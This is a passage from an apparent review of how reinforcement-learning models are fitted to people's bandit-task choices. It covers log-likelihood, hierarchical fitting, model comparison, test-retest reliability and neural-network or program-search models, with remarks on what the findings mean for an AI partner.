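Here cₜ is the choice in round t and θ is the set of parameters. Each parameter is normally a single number for the whole session, as *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* explains, so if a person explores less as they tire, the fitted value averages over the change.

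Suppose the person who pulled B and got 0, then pulled A three times and got 1, 1 and 0, now pulls A again. The delta rule with α = 0.5 and β = 3 gives their five choices probabilities of 0.50, 0.68, 0.82, 0.87 and 0.64, with a product of 0.153. Thompson sampling gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.67, 0.83, 0.90 and 0.80, with a product of 0.200.

With hundreds of choices, such products become too small to handle. A computer that multiplies 0.5 by itself 1,100 times in standard double-precision arithmetic gets exactly zero. Researchers therefore add up the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The total, the log-likelihood, is zero for perfect prediction and falls as the predictions get worse. For the fifth choice alone, the log-likelihoods are:

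- epsilon-greedy: ln 0.95 = −0.05
- Thompson sampling: ln 0.80 = −0.22
- delta rule: ln 0.64 = −0.45
- strict win-stay-lose-shift: ln 0 = minus infinity.

If a model gives zero probability to even one choice the person made, its total log-likelihood is minus infinity, however well it predicts the other choices. The usual remedy is to add a lapse rate, the share of rounds in which we assume the person chooses at random. With a lapse rate of 5% and two options, the probability of A under win-stay-lose-shift rises from 0 to 0.05/2 = 0.025, and the log-likelihood of that choice is −3.69.

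So a single choice can count heavily even against a rule that allows some errors. The other three rules' scores are much closer together. Epsilon-greedy scores best of the three because it gave A the highest probability, but that probability is only 1.5 times the delta rule's. If the person had pulled B, epsilon-greedy would have scored −3.00, against −1.61 for Thompson sampling and −1.01 for the delta rule. If the person actually pulled A 64% of the time in situations like this one, the delta rule would score 0.46 higher than epsilon-greedy per choice on average, and ten such choices would typically be about 100 times as probable under the delta rule.

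### Searching for the best values

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameter values with the highest log-likelihood. For a rule with one or two parameters, a researcher can calculate the log-likelihood at every point on a grid. With more parameters the grid becomes too large, so researchers usually start from a guess and let an algorithm adjust the values in whatever direction increases the log-likelihood.

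The search can end on a small peak while a higher one lies elsewhere. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* that the fitting problem for a broad family of delta rules is not convex, so a search is not guaranteed to find the best values. Wilson and Collins recommend repeating the search from many random starting points and keeping the best result. Researchers can plot the best score found so far against the number of starts to see when further starts stop helping.

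### How learning rate and inverse temperature trade off

A second difficulty remains even when the search finds the true peak, because the peak may be the top of a long ridge. Suppose the person in the example goes on to make ten choices in all:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | B | A | A | A | A | B | A | A | B | A |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

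The next table gives the log-likelihood of these choices under the basic delta rule for four pairs of parameters. The last column is for a different history, in which a new player has won ten times in a row on A, then lost three times on it, and has never tried B.

| α | β | Log-likelihood of the ten choices | P(A) after ten wins and three losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | −5.94 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 5 | −5.97 | 0.48 |
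| 0.4 | 2.5 | −6.15 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 10 | −8.19 | 0.05 |

The top three pairs explain the choices almost equally well, although the learning rate in one is four times that in another. In all three, α times β is 1. Raising α to 0.4 while leaving β at 10 makes the choices nearly ten times less probable than under the first pair.

The algebra in Zhu and colleagues' paper shows where the ridge comes from. In their version, all values start at zero and fade when the person leaves an arm alone. A reward received k rounds ago then adds

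αβ(1 − α)^(k−1)

to the arm's score in the softmax formula. The most recent reward counts for αβ, so a slow learner who follows their estimates closely reacts to it exactly as a fast learner who follows them loosely does. They differ in how long they remember. A reward from five rounds ago keeps 66% of its original weight when α is 0.1 but only 13% when α is 0.4. In the basic delta rule the same fading happens with each new pull of the arm.

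This also suggests that a long run of wins followed by a sudden run of losses would separate the pairs, because the slow learner would still prefer A after the losses while the fast learner would have turned against it. A task in which payouts never change after the first few rounds produces few such reversals. In *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, rewards were fully predictable, and the researchers could not estimate the two parameters independently. They fixed the learning rate at 0.06 for everyone, then repeated the analysis with six other values between 0.01 and 0.20 to check whether that value had affected the results.

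Zhu and colleagues used the same formula to speed up fitting. They required only that a reward's weight never grow with age, rather than that it shrink by a constant factor. This makes fitting a convex problem, so a computer can find the best fit without getting stuck on a worse one. Their method matched the best existing ones in accuracy and took much less time.

### Why it helps to fit many people together

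Maximum likelihood can give very poor estimates when one person has made few choices. In the first five rounds of the example, the person pulled the arm with the higher estimate every time the estimates differed. With α at 0.5, the likelihood is 0.153 when β is 3 and 0.485 when β is 20, and it keeps rising as β increases. The maximum-likelihood estimate of β is therefore infinite, which would describe someone who never pulls the arm with the lower estimate, and five choices are too few to support that conclusion.

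Hierarchical Bayesian fitting uses other people's data to rule out such extremes. It treats each person's parameters as draws from a group distribution and estimates its centre and spread together with the individual values. Suppose the group's inverse temperatures follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 3, with about two-thirds of people between 1.8 and 4.9. Multiplying this curve by the likelihood of the five choices gives a most probable β of about 3.8. As the person makes more choices, the likelihood becomes more sharply peaked and the group distribution has less effect on the estimate.

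In practice the calculation can't be solved with a formula, so researchers draw thousands of samples from the distribution of plausible parameter values. In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) ran four separate sequences of 2,000 samples for each model, discarded the first half of each sequence, and then checked that the four had settled on the same distribution. The samples also show how uncertain each estimate is, whereas maximum likelihood returns only a single best value.

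When Witte and colleagues switched from separate fits to hierarchical ones, they got fewer extreme estimates and better predictions of held-out choices. The group distribution would also give an AI partner a reasonable first guess about a person it has never met. But a hierarchical fit will make an unusual person, such as someone who really does choose almost without error, look more ordinary than they are until they have made enough choices to outweigh the group distribution.

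### Comparing rules

A rule with more parameters can bend itself to fit accidents in the data, so the highest likelihood is not enough to pick a winner. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty:

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln T,

where L is the likelihood at the best-fitting values, k is the number of free parameters and T is the number of choices. The lowest score wins.

For the ten choices above, the delta rule's best log-likelihood is about −5.93, compared with −5.73 for Thompson sampling and −6.93 for random guessing, neither of which has free parameters. The BIC scores, where lower is better, are 16.5 for the delta rule, 11.5 for Thompson sampling and 13.9 for guessing. The delta rule predicts the choices better than guessing does but has a worse BIC, because its better fit lowers the score by only about 2 points over ten choices, while the penalty for its two parameters adds 4.6.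 If its advantage continued at the same rate, the delta rule would overtake guessing after about 36 choices.

The alternative is to fit each rule to part of the data and score its predictions for the rest. This directly tests whether the rule can predict choices it has not seen, as an AI partner must. Danwitz and colleagues used a version that estimates how well all the other choices predict each one, without refitting the model every time. But choices in a learning task are not independent. Each left-out choice affected what the person saw next, so later choices contain information about it. A researcher can avoid this by holding out whole rounds in a task with many separate rounds, but not in the restless bandit, which has a single long run.

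### Testing the method on simulated people

Before trusting these results, a researcher can test the whole procedure on simulated data, where the right answer is known. To check parameter recovery, they choose a range of parameter values, ideally the range seen in real people, and simulate a player with each set of values. The simulated players do the same task as the participants, with the same number of rounds. The researcher then fits the rule to the simulated choices and plots the recovered values against the true ones. A loose relationship means the task is too short or the code has a bug, and a tight but shifted one means the estimates are biased.

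Researchers also need to check whether the recovered parameters are correlated with each other. If the simulated players' learning rates and inverse temperatures were unrelated but their estimates are correlated, errors in one estimate are offsetting errors in the other. Without this check, a researcher might mistake the same correlation in real data for a fact about people.

Wilson and Collins ran this check on the delta rule with 1,000 simulated players, each making 1,000 choices between arms that paid 20% and 80% of the time. Recovery was good when β was between about 1 and 10. Below that range, the players chose almost at random, so their choices showed little about what they had learned. Above it, they nearly always took the arm that seemed better, so a β of 20 produced much the same choices as a β of 40. Having more choices also improved recovery in Danwitz and colleagues' simulations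 of the restless bandit, where the correlation between true and recovered values rose from around 0.8 with 100 choices to around 0.93 with 300.

Estimates can also be wrong if the model leaves out a habit unrelated to learning. Wilson and Collins simulated players who preferred the left or right arm, then fitted models to their choices with and without a term for that preference. Without the term, the model treated the preference as noise, and its estimates of both the learning rate and the inverse temperature were wrong more often.

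Model recovery applies the same idea to the choice between rules. The researcher simulates players from every candidate rule, fits all the candidates to every simulated player, and counts how often each rule fits best. The counts go into a confusion matrix, a grid whose rows show which rule produced the data and whose columns show which rule fit best. If the method works perfectly, every player is counted on the diagonal.

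Wilson and Collins did this with five models, ranging from random responding to a delta rule combined with a tendency to repeat recent choices. When the simulated players were noisy, the combined model won only 30% of the time on data it had produced, while random responding always won on its own data. But a researcher with real data knows only which model won, and has to infer which one produced the choices. If all five were equally likely beforehand, the combined model was 97% likely to be the true one when it won. Random responding was only 54% likely to be the true one when it won, because many noisy learners also looked random. The models were much easier to tell apart when the players' choices were less noisy.

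Even perfect recovery is a best case, since the simulated players really did follow one of the rules. No person is certain to.

### Signs of a bad fit

Estimates that pile up at the edge of the allowed range are often a warning. A β at its upper limit may mean that the person chose against their own value estimates too rarely for the data to show how noisy their choices are. A learning rate of 1 may mean that they respond only to the last outcome, in which case win-stay-lose-shift would describe them more simply. Refitting with a different limit helps to show whether the data or the limit set the value. A Bayesian fit can also produce a parameter distribution with several peaks, so that its average falls between values that each fit better. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* describes a four-armed bandit study that excluded three people because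 their fits had several peaks.

A model can also predict each choice well and still behave nothing like the person. Wilson and Collins describe a simulated learner on a task where the good arm turned bad partway through. A model that merely repeats recent choices fitted this learner better than win-stay-lose-shift did, because learners often repeat themselves. But the repeating model doesn't use rewards, so when the researchers simulated it on the task, it never switched to the new good arm. It had predicted the learner's choices well because each prediction was based on the learner's own previous choices, which already included the switch.

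The opposite can happen too. In another of their simulations, players had to learn which of three actions went with each of three pictures, but some players could not see the pictures. A model that was given the pictures predicted the blind players' choices better than those of players who could see, because the blind players chose less erratically. But when the fitted model made its own choices, it learned the task far better than the blind players had. Both failures would matter to an AI partner, because predicting what a person would do after events that haven't happened yet requires running the model forward from the model's own simulated choices.

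Finally, the winning rule's lead over its rivals may be too small to be meaningful. Thompson sampling beat the delta rule by 5 BIC points on the ten choices above, but nearly all of that came from BIC's penalty for parameters. The choices were only 1.2 times as probable under Thompson sampling as under the delta rule. More rounds of the same kind might slowly separate the two, but it is more efficient to look for histories for which their predictions differ. Reordering A's rewards produces such histories, because the order changes the delta rule's prediction but not Thompson sampling's.

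## Whether the fitted numbers hold for the same person later

An AI partner that tailors its help to someone relies on parameters fitted to that person's past choices. This works only if the parameters still describe the person in later sessions. Good parameter recovery doesn't guarantee that, because recovery tests use simulated players with fixed learning rates, and a real player's learning rate may change with practice, tiredness or boredom.

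Researchers check this by testing the same people twice. Test-retest reliability is how far people keep their positions relative to one another from one session to the next. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people across sessions).

An ICC of 1 means that everyone scores the same relative to the others both times, and an ICC of 0 means that a person's first score does not help predict their second.

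### The same people six weeks apart

Witte and colleagues recruited people online to do their three bandit tasks, three working-memory tests and five questionnaires in one session of about 80 minutes. Of these, 236 passed checks for attention and adequate performance. Six weeks later, 175 of the 236 repeated everything and passed the same checks. Everyone in a session faced the same payouts.

The researchers estimated two main parameters in each task. They call the weight on estimated value "value-guided exploration", and it works like an inverse temperature. Directed exploration is the weight on uncertainty. In the Horizon task, each score is the difference in the relevant weight between long and short games.

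The ICCs in the next table ignore any change shared by the whole group. The regret figures come from the *Supplementary information for “Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks”*.

| Measure | Horizon task | Two-armed bandit | Restless bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-guided exploration | 0.105 | 0.473 | 0.471 |
| Directed exploration | 0.300 | 0.511 | 0.513 |
| Switch rate | 0.686 | 0.621 | 0.562 |
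| Regret | 0.701 | 0.372 | 0.259 |

The reliability of all six parameters is well below 0.75, the level that Witte and colleagues count as good. The same people were much more consistent on the other tests, with ICCs of 0.72 to 0.77 for working memory and 0.74 to 0.89 for the questionnaires. Careless participants are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the parameters' low reliability.

The switch rate is the share of rounds in which a person picks a different arm than in the previous round. It can be calculated without fitting a model, and it was more reliable than any of the model parameters. An AI partner could use it to predict how soon someone will leave an arm, but it doesn't show why they leave.

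The low scores in the Horizon task come partly from taking the difference between a person's long-game and short-game weights, which removes what the weights have in common but keeps the errors in both estimates. When the researchers used the long games alone, the ICC for value-guided exploration rose from 0.105 to 0.610, but the ICC for directed exploration fell from 0.300 to 0.183, so subtraction was not the only problem. Exploring also helped so little in this version of the task that people had little reason to settle on a consistent way of doing it.

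Scores from different tasks also agreed poorly within a single session. Directed exploration correlated at 0.39 between the two-armed and restless bandits, but the Horizon score correlated with those two measures at only 0.12 and 0.17. Value-guided exploration correlated at −0.17 between the same two bandits, so people who followed value more closely in one tended to follow it slightly less closely in the other. Switch rates agreed better, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.49.

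### What a reliability of 0.5 means for one person

Suppose an AI partner measures someone's directed exploration in the two-armed bandit as two standard deviations above average. If scores vary equally in both sessions, the best prediction of the person's distance from average in the next session is their current distance multiplied by the reliability. With the two-armed bandit's reliability of 0.51, the prediction is about one standard deviation above average. With the Horizon task's reliability of 0.30, it is 0.6 standard deviations above average.

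These predictions are also uncertain. If scores follow a bell curve and the reliability is 0.51, the spread of possible next scores is √(1 − 0.51²) = 0.86 standard deviations, compared with 1 for someone the AI has no data on, so the first session narrows the range by only 14%. Someone who scored two standard deviations above average has about a 12% chance of scoring below average next time, or about 26% if the reliability is 0.30.

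A hierarchical fit to one session moves each person's estimate towards the group average, but it does not correct for change between sessions, because a single session contains no information about how much people change. The ICCs for the two-armed and restless bandits already come from hierarchical estimates. An AI partner that used such an estimate a few weeks later would have to move it towards the average again.

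More sessions would help. If a person's departures from their usual level are unrelated from one session to the next, the average of k sessions has a reliability of

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R),

where R is the reliability of one session. Four sessions would raise 0.51 to 0.81, while a measure that starts at 0.30 would need ten to get that far. So an AI partner that works with someone every week could come to know them reasonably well, but one that adapts fully after a single session would often be adapting to a temporary pattern.

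A person's fitted parameter can differ at a later test because the estimate was noisy, the person changed, or the parameter measured something different in the new setting. Collecting more data in the same session reduces only the noise.

### Noisy estimates

Witte and colleagues fitted the same Horizon task choices in two ways. When they fitted each person separately, the weight on value in short games had a correlation of only 0.16 between sessions. With a hierarchical fit, the correlation was 0.52. Because the choices were the same, the lower correlation mostly reflected poor estimates.

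Hierarchical fits also predicted new choices better than separate fits across the six weeks. For short games, hierarchical estimates from the first session gave the second session's choices a log-likelihood of −1,988, compared with −2,884 for separate fits. An AI partner would have a similar task, predicting a person's later choices from their earlier ones. But both sets of estimates were specific to the individual, so the comparison doesn't show how much better they were than the group average.

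Pike and colleagues also found that reliability depended on the fitting method, across a wider range of tasks. They gave 548 people a four-armed bandit with shifting chances of gains and losses, a two-armed bandit with "safe" and "risky" labels, and three tasks involving mental effort, gambles and a bias towards the more rewarding option. Two weeks later, 115 of them returned. Recovery was excellent for most parameters, but the average test-retest reliability was only 0.426 when they fitted the two sessions separately. It rose to 0.635 when they fitted both sessions together and estimated the correlation between sessions as part of the model.

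The paper describes reliability as good to excellent, which fits the higher figure better than the lower one. The higher figure is the better guide to how stable people are, because the joint fit allows for noise in each estimate. But an AI partner that has seen only one session can't use a second to improve its estimate of the first, so the lower figure is more relevant to it. In the task measuring bias towards the more rewarding option, three of the four parameters had a reliability of zero with either fitting method.

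Comparing test-retest reliability with parameter recovery is one way to separate noise from real change. Recovery shows how well the method would do if people behaved exactly the same way each time, so it sets an upper limit on reliability. *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* (Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for 39 people tested two weeks apart. In each of 153 rounds, participants predicted the result of a lottery from a video of an adviser and a pie chart showing the true odds. The adviser was reliably helpful at first but later switched between helping and misleading them.

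Most of the model's seven parameters had ICCs below 0.5. The parameter for how strongly perceived changes in the adviser sped up learning had a recovery of only 0.44, so it could not have been very reliable in people. Its ICC was 0.04, or 0.40 without four influential participants. The baseline learning rate also had an ICC below 0.5, but its recovery was 0.96, so the noise that recovery measures explains little of its instability. These figures are rough because there were only 39 participants.

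Low reliability also occurs outside learning tasks. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* reports ICCs of 0.55, 0.41 and 0.28 for the three parameters of a model of task performance, fitted to 58 people on two visits.

### People who change between sessions

Practice is the most obvious source of real change. Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025) studied its effect in *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, using a game in which people learn whether to press a key to repair each robot or leave it alone. With some robots they can win points, and with others they can lose them. People tend to act when they could win and hold back when they could lose, even when that is the wrong response, and the model has parameters for both biases.

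In the first experiment, 103 people played the game up to four times over 28 days. They saw each of eight robots 30 times and chose correctly 85% of the time in the first session, then close to 100% in later ones. The robots came in matching pairs, one to repair and one to leave alone, so players could work out some answers by elimination, and comments from several participants suggest that they did. Once nearly everyone was close to perfect, people's choices differed little. The correlation between people's rankings in different sessions averaged about 0.40 for both the bias towards acting to win and the learning rate for rewards.

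For the second experiment, Zorowitz and colleagues used 24 robots, showed each only 8 to 12 times, and removed the predictable pairing. A new group of 110 people still improved with practice, but by much less, and most stayed below the ceiling. The correlations for the same two parameters rose to 0.71 and 0.85. This is good evidence that task design can make a large difference, although the researchers also changed the colours and the timing. The improvement in reliability looks smaller on some measures. For the bias towards holding back to avoid a loss, the rank correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.69, but the ICC was 0.692 in both experiments.

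Because most of the change came after the first session, Zorowitz and colleagues suggest giving people a familiarisation session before measuring them. This works better in a laboratory than for an AI partner, whose help may be most useful while the person is still new to the task.

Practice can also change a bandit model's parameters over several weeks. Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, had 90 people do seven tasks a week for 12 weeks, including a two-armed bandit with safe and risky labels. The ICCs were 0.49 for the weight on value, 0.61 for relative uncertainty and 0.62 for the term based on total uncertainty. All three weights grew with practice. The weight on value seemed to rise gradually, while the two uncertainty weights jumped between the first and second weeks and then fluctuated.

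Schurr and colleagues also simulated players whose parameters never changed and fitted their choices in the same way. The simulated players' estimates were almost perfectly stable, so having too few choices cannot explain why real people's estimates were less stable. They conclude that the people changed. But people may instead have departed from the assumed rule in different ways each week, which a simulation based on that rule would not show.

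Participants also reported their mood each week. When they were in a better mood, they gave less weight to relative uncertainty, but mood accounted for only about 6% of the variation in that weight over time, compared with 29% for practice. Most of the rest had no identified cause. An AI partner would therefore gain little by asking people how they felt, at least in this task.

In the advice study, practice changed two parameters noticeably but lowered their ICCs by only 0.02 and 0.03, so average improvement was not the main reason people's relative positions changed. Karvelis and colleagues suspect that changes in mood, motivation or energy explain much of the remaining instability, though they did not measure any of these. People may also have learned different things from the first session, and the comparison cannot separate that from noise.

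The fitting method can affect whether practice appears to change a parameter. In the four-armed bandit task in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, people seemed more sensitive to rewards and more prone to random choices in the second session. Neither change was significant when the researchers fitted both sessions with one shared group distribution, which pulls the two sets of estimates towards the same average.

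A physical intervention may affect some parameters more than others. *Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration* compared the same people's choices with and without a tyrosine supplement. The correlation between the two conditions was 0.59 for directed exploration and 0.65 for the tendency to repeat choices, but −0.02 for how closely choices followed value. The study attributes the near-zero correlation to the supplement. If the supplement had affected everyone equally, people would have kept their relative positions, so either it affected people differently or the parameter was unstable even without it.

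### Parameters that mean different things in different tasks

Researchers often compare learning rates across studies as if a learning rate were a personal trait, like height. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*. They gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks. In the butterfly task, people learned which flower each of four butterflies preferred, from feedback that was sometimes misleading. In the box task, one of two boxes held a coin 75% of the time and the other never did, and the boxes swapped roles without warning. In the picture task, people learned which of three buttons went with each picture, and every correct answer earned a reward.

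The average learning rate after a reward was 0.22 in the butterfly task, 0.77 in the box task and 0.07 in the picture task. At these rates, one reward of 1 would raise an estimate of 0.5 to 0.61, 0.885 and 0.535 respectively. Learning rates differed more between tasks than between people within a task. Some of this makes sense as adaptation, because people have to update quickly when the boxes can swap at any time. The models also differed, and the one for the picture task had a separate working-memory component, which may have accounted for much of the fast learning in that task.

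People's rankings carried over between tasks better than the values themselves, but only for some pairs of tasks. People with a higher learning rate after rewards in the butterfly task tended to have a higher one in both other tasks, but the rates in the box and picture tasks did not predict each other. The learning rate after unrewarded choices even showed opposite age patterns, with a low at around 13 to 15 in the box task and a rise into early adulthood in the picture task. An unrewarded choice was always a mistake in the picture task but could be bad luck in the box task, so reacting strongly to it helped in the picture task and hurt in the box task.

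To check whether noise had caused the disagreement, Eckstein and colleagues simulated players who used the same parameters in all three tasks. The simulated players' fitted parameters agreed between every pair of tasks, but for real people most parameters agreed significantly less. A learning rate fitted to someone's choices in one activity may therefore be a poor guide for an AI partner helping them in another, even on the same day. The person's choices in the second activity are better evidence.

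Pike and colleagues, who tested adults, found little more agreement between tasks. Learning rates were unrelated across tasks, but only two tasks had them, and one of those was the task with very poor reliability. Parameters resembling an inverse temperature were more closely related, but the strongest correlation, between the two bandit tasks, was only 0.35 even after the researchers allowed for noise. Grouping the parameters by task described the data better than grouping them by what they were supposed to measure, though neither grouping fitted well.

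Witte and colleagues had more success after simplifying their models. They dropped the term based on total uncertainty from the two-armed bandit model and used only the long games from the Horizon task. On average, the individual parameters became no more reliable, but the measures of value-guided exploration agreed better across tasks. They could then estimate a common factor, which captures what the three tasks' scores share. Scores on this factor had a correlation of 0.78 across the six weeks, far above the ICCs of most of the individual parameters. All three tasks contributed substantially to the factor.

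The same approach worked less well for directed exploration. The model containing both factors gave a usable solution only for the second session. In the first session, the directed exploration factor reflected mainly the restless bandit, which had a loading (the correlation between a task's score and the factor) of 0.89, compared with 0.44 for the two-armed bandit and 0.14 for the Horizon task. In the restless bandit, people on average avoided uncertain arms in both sessions, with mean bonuses of −0.41 and −0.47, even though seeking out those arms would have earned them more. A high score on that task may therefore mean only that someone avoids uncertainty less than other people do. An AI partner that interpreted the score as a liking for unfamiliar options could suggest them to someone who doesn't want them.

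The scores also correlated with working memory, at 0.37 for value-guided exploration and 0.16 for directed exploration. Witte and colleagues call the exploration factors highly correlated with memory, but even the larger figure corresponds to only about 14% shared variance. Still, the overlap makes choices harder for an AI partner to interpret. None of the three tasks showed people their past rewards, so someone who often picked the worse-looking arm may have been exploring or may have forgotten the other arm's rewards. In the second case, a partner could help by showing the person their past results, but the parameters it had fitted without that display might then no longer apply.

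## Models learned from data instead of written by hand

When a hand-written rule predicts a person's choices poorly, either the rule is wrong or the person chooses erratically, and researchers can't tell which from the rule's score alone. They can find out by training a more flexible model on the same kind of data. If that model predicts new people's choices much better than the rule does, the rule was missing a real pattern.

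### What a network finds that a rule misses

The usual flexible model is a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers, called its state, from one round to the next. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, used a simple version. The last arm a, its reward r and the old state s determine the new state, which determines the probability p of each arm:

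sₜ = tanh(W₁[aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁] + b₁), pₜ = softmax(W₂sₜ + b₂).

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ contain the weights, which are the numbers the researcher fits, and tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. Fitting the weights determines what the modelled person remembers and how a reward changes it, whereas a researcher using the delta rule decides both in advance.

Researchers fit the network much as they fit a rule. They start with random weights, feed in a person's choices and rewards round by round, and adjust the weights to raise the log-likelihood of each next choice. This is a form of behaviour cloning. With 32 numbers in its state, such a network has 1,348 weights in a four-armed task, so it could fit chance patterns in the training data. Researchers therefore score it on people whose data they did not use for fitting. If it predicts those people's choices well, the choices were at least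 that predictable, so the amount by which it outscores a rule is a minimum estimate of what the rule misses.

Eckstein and colleagues collected 617,871 choices from 862 people in a four-armed bandit whose payouts drifted between 1 and 100 points. Each person played blocks of 150 rounds with new reward sequences. They fitted their models to the choices of 690 people, used data from 86 others to choose settings such as the size of the network, and tested the models on the remaining 86. Random guessing would predict 25% of choices correctly.

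| Model | What it uses to value the arm just pulled | Score on new people |
|---|---|---|
| Best hand-written rule | The arm's reward and old value, in fixed equations | 60.6% |
| Networks in place of the rule's equations | The arm's reward and old value, combined in any way | 60.8% |
| Context network | The same, plus the values of the other arms | 65.4% |
| Memory network | The arm's reward and a learned memory of earlier rewards | 68.3% |
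| Unrestricted network | No separate values: rewards and choices combined freely | 68.3% |

The paper's formula for these scores gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model assigned to the arms people chose, although the paper describes them as the percentage of choices predicted correctly. The gap between 60.6% and 68.3% compounds with each choice. At those averages, a block of 150 choices is about 60 million times as probable under the unrestricted network as under the rule.

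The hand-written rule was the best of 48 variants and had six parameters, including ones for forgetting and repetition. Replacing its equations with networks made no significant difference, and the networks learned an almost linear update much like the delta rule. Changing how the delta rule responds to rewards therefore won't close the gap if the model still stores only one value per arm and the person's last choice.

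Adding information about the other arms closed more than half of the gap. A reward of 50 points may feel disappointing when the other arms usually give 90 and generous when they usually give 10. The memory network closed the rest of the gap by separating what a person remembers from how they value an arm. It computes an arm's new value directly from the latest reward, without using the old value, and its memory of earlier rewards determines how strongly the latest reward affects the new value.

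People were more likely to stay with an arm whose reward had just risen. The memory network also reproduced this behaviour, which simpler models got wrong. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 40 and then 60, while another gives 80 and then 60. Starting from 50 with a learning rate of 0.5, the delta rule estimates the first arm's value at 52.5 and the second's at 62.5. It therefore predicts that people are more likely to stay with the second arm, even though the first arm's reward has just risen.

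People also explored in an orderly way, often trying all four arms in four consecutive rounds. This happened 5.4 times per person on average, compared with 4.6 times when the memory network made its own choices and 2.7 times when the networks with the rule's structure did. An AI partner that recognised this pattern could predict the fourth arm after seeing the first three, whereas one using softmax would treat the four choices as random and unrelated.

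Each model used a single set of parameters for everyone, which may have favoured the networks. A network's state can reflect how often a person switched early in a block, while the rule's learning rate is the same for everyone. Eckstein and colleagues report further analyses in which such differences between people did not explain the memory network's lead, but they accept that some of their conclusions may partly reflect these differences.

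### Learning through habit and working memory

Evidence from a different kind of task also counts against gradual value learning. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) reanalysed seven data sets from 594 people. In six of them, people learned which of three actions went with each picture, with two to six pictures to learn at a time and feedback that was always accurate.

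People can remember the right answers for two pictures, but six overload their memory, and a slower kind of learning should take over. If that learning followed the delta rule, each wrong answer would lower the value of the chosen action, so people would repeat an old mistake less often than they made a new one. In four of the five data sets with six-picture blocks, people showed no such tendency in those blocks.

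Collins explains this with two processes. Working memory learns from feedback at once but forgets quickly and can hold only a few items. Habit is slower and strengthens whatever action the person took, right or wrong. Suppose an action's value and habit strength both start at 1/3, and the person wrongly chooses it three times. With a learning rate of 0.1, the delta rule lowers its value to 0.24, while habit raises its strength to 0.51. Working memory with habit fitted people's choices better than working memory with a delta rule in all six data sets, and in the seventh, where feedback was sometimes misleading.

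A person relying on habit alone would choose at chance. But working memory steers them towards the good action, and habit then strengthens that action because they choose it more often. In Collins's simulations of a two-armed bandit, this combination resembled ordinary value learning, which may be why researchers have so often mistaken it for that.

Both studies conclude that people do not mainly learn a slowly updated value, but their tasks were very different. In one, the correct action for a picture stayed the same throughout a block, while in the other, the payouts of a four-armed bandit drifted constantly. It is therefore unclear how much of people's repetition in drifting bandits comes from a habit that ignores rewards.

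### Tiny networks and readable programs

Large networks are hard to interpret and need many people's data. In *Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar used networks with a state of only one to four numbers and fitted a separate network to each animal or person. Across six reward-learning tasks, these networks often predicted choices better than hand-written models and as well as larger networks. In the animal tasks, they outperformed every hand-written model that tracked the same number of changing quantities. When the state has only one or two numbers, a researcher can plot how each outcome changes them and compare the plot with that of a familiar rule.

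Even these small networks, with one or two units, have 40 to 80 weights. They needed 500 to 3,000 choices from an individual to outperform hand-written models, while a session of the restless bandit described earlier provides only 200. To reduce the number of choices needed, Ji-An and colleagues first trained a large "teacher" network on data from all subjects. They then trained each individual's small network to match the teacher's choice probabilities, which carry more information than the choices alone. For one mouse, this cut the number needed from 3,000 to 350.

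A more readable alternative is a short computer program. In program search, a language model writes programs that predict the next choice, and software fits each program's parameters and scores its predictions. The language model then edits the better programs, and the cycle repeats. Castro and colleagues applied this method to choice data in 2025 with their system CogFunSearch. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) reports that programs from such earlier searches did not predict as accurately as networks.

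Their own search comes much closer. They first search for the most accurate program, of any length, and then for simpler programs that keep a set share of its improvement over a hand-written rule. They used this method on five data sets from people, rats, flies and monkeys. On the human data, which appear to be those of Eckstein and colleagues, the most accurate programs beat the hand-written rule by 5.8 percentage points and scored 0.9 points below a recurrent network. Because the researchers fitted the programs' parameters to each person separately, differences between people probably do not explain most of the gap in the earlier comparison.

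The most accurate programs were far too complicated to be useful as explanations. On a standard measure of the effort needed to understand code, they scored on average about 13 times as high as the hand-written models. The simplest programs that kept at least half of the improvement in accuracy were easier to understand than the hand-written models.

The programs learned from human choices contained two unexpected ideas. One was that the latest reward completely replaces an arm's old value, while the values of the other arms move towards the recent average reward. A high reward two rounds ago therefore makes the other arms more attractive without helping the current one. This would explain why people prefer an arm that paid 40 and then 60 to one that paid 80 and then 60. The other, found in two of the programs, was that choosing a different arm once removes the tendency to repeat the previous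 arm. Kasenberg and colleagues found signs of both patterns when they went back to the data, though a new experiment would be a stronger test.

An automatic search can also produce programs that score well by using data that would not be available when the prediction is made. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) checks for this by scrambling the data from later rounds and rejecting any program whose earlier predictions change. It also rejects programs that use the choice they are supposed to predict, and has the language model simplify programs whose parameters overlap too much. These checks are essential for an AI partner, which has to predict a person's choice before it is made.

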